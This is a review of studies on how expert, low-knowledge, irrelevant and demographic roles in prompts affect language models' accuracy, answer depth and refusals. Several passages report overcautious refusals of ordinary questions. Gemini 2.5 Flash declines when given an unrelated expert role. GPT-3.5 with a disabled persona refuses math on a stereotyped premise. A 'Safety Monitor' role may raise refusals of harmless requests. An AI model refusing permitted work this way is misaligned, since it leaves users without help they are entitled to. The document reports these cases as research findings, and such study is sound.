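On GPQA Diamond, no expert role reliably improved any model, even when the expertise matched the question. The only significant gain, 9.8 percentage points in accuracy, came from telling Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was a young child who sometimes mixes things up. Basil and colleagues treat this as a quirk of one model, and an odd result is not surprising among so many comparisons.

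On MMLU-Pro, expert roles did not significantly improve accuracy in five of the six models. The sixth, Gemini 2.0 Flash, improved with five expert roles (by 8.9 points as an engineering expert, for example). Roles that implied little knowledge often reduced accuracy. On GPQA Diamond, for example, o4-mini did worse as a layperson, a young child and a toddler.

The standard instructions in these tests already described the model as "a very intelligent assistant", so the results show what an expert role adds to that description. The role might add more to an empty prompt.

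When Gemini 2.5 Flash was given a role in an unrelated field, it declined to answer in an average of 10.56 of the 25 attempts per question, usually on the grounds that it lacked the expertise. It was portraying someone without the relevant knowledge, though the model itself had lost none.

Lennart Meincke, one of the researchers, says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert* that when language models first came out, people expected personas to help, "but it matters less today". That fits the idea that post-training has made expert roles mostly redundant.

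*A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) reports the opposite, that roles improve reasoning across tasks and model sizes. Its method combines the role with step-by-step reasoning, and it raises the question of whether roles still help models trained to reason automatically. Basil and colleagues tested two such models, o3-mini and o4-mini, and found no reliable gain. The two papers' results do agree on low-knowledge roles, since changing "expert" to "amateur" reduced accuracy.

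### Names and favourite colours

*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open-weight models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Expert roles helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. Accuracy rose by about 0.8 percentage points with each step towards a more specialised expert, for instance from "math" to "abstract algebra" to "groups and rings". Irrelevant details in a role can also affect accuracy.

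The researchers also told the models that they had a certain name or favourite colour. The worst of the twelve names or six colours significantly reduced accuracy on 14% to 59% of the tasks, in some cases by almost 30 points. Looking only at the worst case exaggerates the problem, but these details also lowered accuracy on average. Instructions to ignore irrelevant attributes helped only the largest models.

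A favourite colour is unrelated to mathematical ability, so some of the effect of any role may come simply from adding a sentence to the prompt. Tests of an expert role should therefore compare it with both an irrelevant role and no role.

### Better tone, worse recall

In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) argue that the effect of a role depends on when the model learned the ability a task needs. Roles should help with tone, format and refusals, which models learn in post-training, but should interfere with recalling facts learned in pre-training.

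In the main analysis, a short expert role reduced accuracy on MMLU from 71.6% to 68.0%, and a long one reduced it to 66.3%. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended tasks that another model scores from 1 to 10, scores rose by 0.65 for extracting information from a text, 0.60 for science and technology, and 0.40 for reasoning. They fell by 0.65 for coding, 0.20 for the humanities, and 0.10 for mathematics. Many of these scores have an uncertainty of 0.3 to 0.5, so the smaller changes could be noise.

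The largest benefit was in refusals. A long description of a "Safety Monitor" raised the share of harmful requests a model refused on one benchmark from 53.2% to 70.9%. But this description is close to an instruction to refuse, and the refusal rate doesn't show whether the model also refused harmless requests.

The averages for three post-trained models show how much the effects vary:

| No role → expert role | MMLU accuracy | MT-Bench score | Harmful requests refused |
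|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% → 69.0% | 7.56 → 7.53 | 60.3% → 67.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% → 58.4% | 8.74 → 7.16 | 85.5% → 87.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% → 46.3% | 7.23 → 7.46 | 52.9% → 62.0% |

Llama's accuracy on social science questions fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Forgetting facts wouldn't normally push a model below chance. It seems more likely that the role often stopped Llama from answering in a form the test could score. If so, the role damaged recall less than the table suggests.

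Two other models, trained on a reasoning model's output, improved at reasoning, coding and science whatever role they were given. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the extra text in the prompt, not to expertise. All the models in the table have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the results may differ for larger ones.

### More expert answers to open questions

Multiple-choice tests can miss the benefits of a role, because most people who ask for a doctor's or lawyer's view want more than a choice from fixed options. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open-ended questions and another model score the answers out of 5. Carefully chosen expert roles raised the score for depth from 3.64 to 3.92 but lowered clarity from 4.90 to 4.55. Accuracy hardly changed (4.05 against 4.01). Overall, the roles slightly improved responses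 to requests for advice and slightly worsened explanations of concepts.

In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on requests from real conversations in which users assigned a role. They compared each request with a version without the role. Both versions included requirements that a program could check, such as writing exactly eight sentences. The table shows the change in percentage points when the prompt included the role.

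| | Expert depth | Meeting exact requirements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | −20.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −17.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | −29.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | +19.3 | −28.9 |

In one example, a user wanted code to predict and prevent sepsis in patients with brain or spinal cord injuries. Without a role, the model produced a generic method. When asked to approach the task "as a data scientist", it also included a warning that the usual aggressive fluid treatment can be dangerous after a brain injury. The words "data scientist" don't convey this fact, so the model must have already had this information and left it out of the first answer.

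Answers written with a role were still deeper after Ji and colleagues adjusted for length, but they were not necessarily more accurate. Models from different companies, used as judges, gave conflicting ratings of whether roles made the factual claims more correct. The answers with a role also contained slightly more unsupported details, such as statistics without a source, apparently because they were longer. A role therefore seems most useful when someone wants an expert's priorities and can check the facts, and least useful when the answer has to meet a strict specification.

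### Reasoning under an assigned identity

Some demographic roles greatly reduced GPT-3.5's accuracy in *Bias Runs Deep* (Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023), although such roles should not affect how well a model reasons. The paper tested 19 personas on 24 sets of questions in subjects such as mathematics, law and medicine. The model's accuracy was 33% lower, in relative terms, as a physically disabled person than as an able-bodied person, and the difference was significant on 23 of the 24 sets. The model also did much worse as a "religious person" than as a "human", but not as a man, a woman or a Caucasian person.

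The model often declined to answer. For example, it wrote that a physically disabled person could not do mathematical calculations, although it rejected this stereotype when asked about it directly. Refusals made up 58% of its errors with the disabled persona. Accuracy still differed between paired personas on questions the model had answered under both. In college mathematics, it was 39% less accurate as a Trump supporter than as an Obama supporter, though that set has only 99 questions.

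The prompts told the model to stay true to the persona, and one asked it to "closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona". These instructions encourage a model to hold back knowledge, which would be reasonable for a toddler, but they don't justify assuming that a disabled person knows less chemistry.

Telling GPT-3.5 not to make stereotypical assumptions had little or no effect. Giving the persona relevant expertise for each subject, such as "a physically disabled historian" for history questions, greatly reduced the gap. So an expert role can help by counteracting a false assumption about ability, even if it doesn't improve the model's normal performance.

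The number of personas that hurt reasoning already varied between models in 2023. Of twelve personas, five did significantly worse than a "human" persona with GPT-4-Turbo, ten with Llama 2, and all twelve with the November version of GPT-3.5.

### A poor test for bias

Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, found almost no such differences. Four models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, answered MMLU questions as people of different sexes, ethnicities and migrant statuses. Of 720 comparisons between personas, five showed a significant difference, and only two remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone could produce up to 36. Each comparison used only 100 questions, so the test could have missed gaps of two or three points.

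The same models showed clear bias when a user asked what salary to request in a job interview. The amounts they suggested differed significantly in 111 of 400 comparisons (27.8%), and they often advised women to ask for less than men. Sorokovikova and colleagues conclude that scores on knowledge tests are a poor measure of bias.

The two tests also differ in whose identity the prompt described, which was the persona's in the knowledge test and the user's in the salary test. A third experiment, in which the models graded a user's answers to MMLU questions, helps separate the effect of this difference from that of the subject. Significant differences between men and women were more common than in the knowledge test, and in every such case the models accepted women's answers more often, including wrong ones. So whose identity the prompt describes seems to matter, as well as the task.

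These results contradict those of Gupta and colleagues less than they first appear to. GPT-3.5's largest losses were with disability and religion personas, which the later study didn't test. The later study's prompts also didn't ask models to mirror a persona's abilities, and they allowed only a single letter as an answer, which left little room for excuses. *From Single to Societal* (2025) similarly found that Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on GPQA varied by only 2.2 points between gender personas.

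Nobody appears to have repeated the tests of disabled and religious personas on the models of 2026, so it is unknown whether those losses persist. The results for o4-mini show that a much later model than GPT-3.5 can still answer worse when a persona implies ignorance, but it is untested whether current models still associate a disability or a religion with ignorance.
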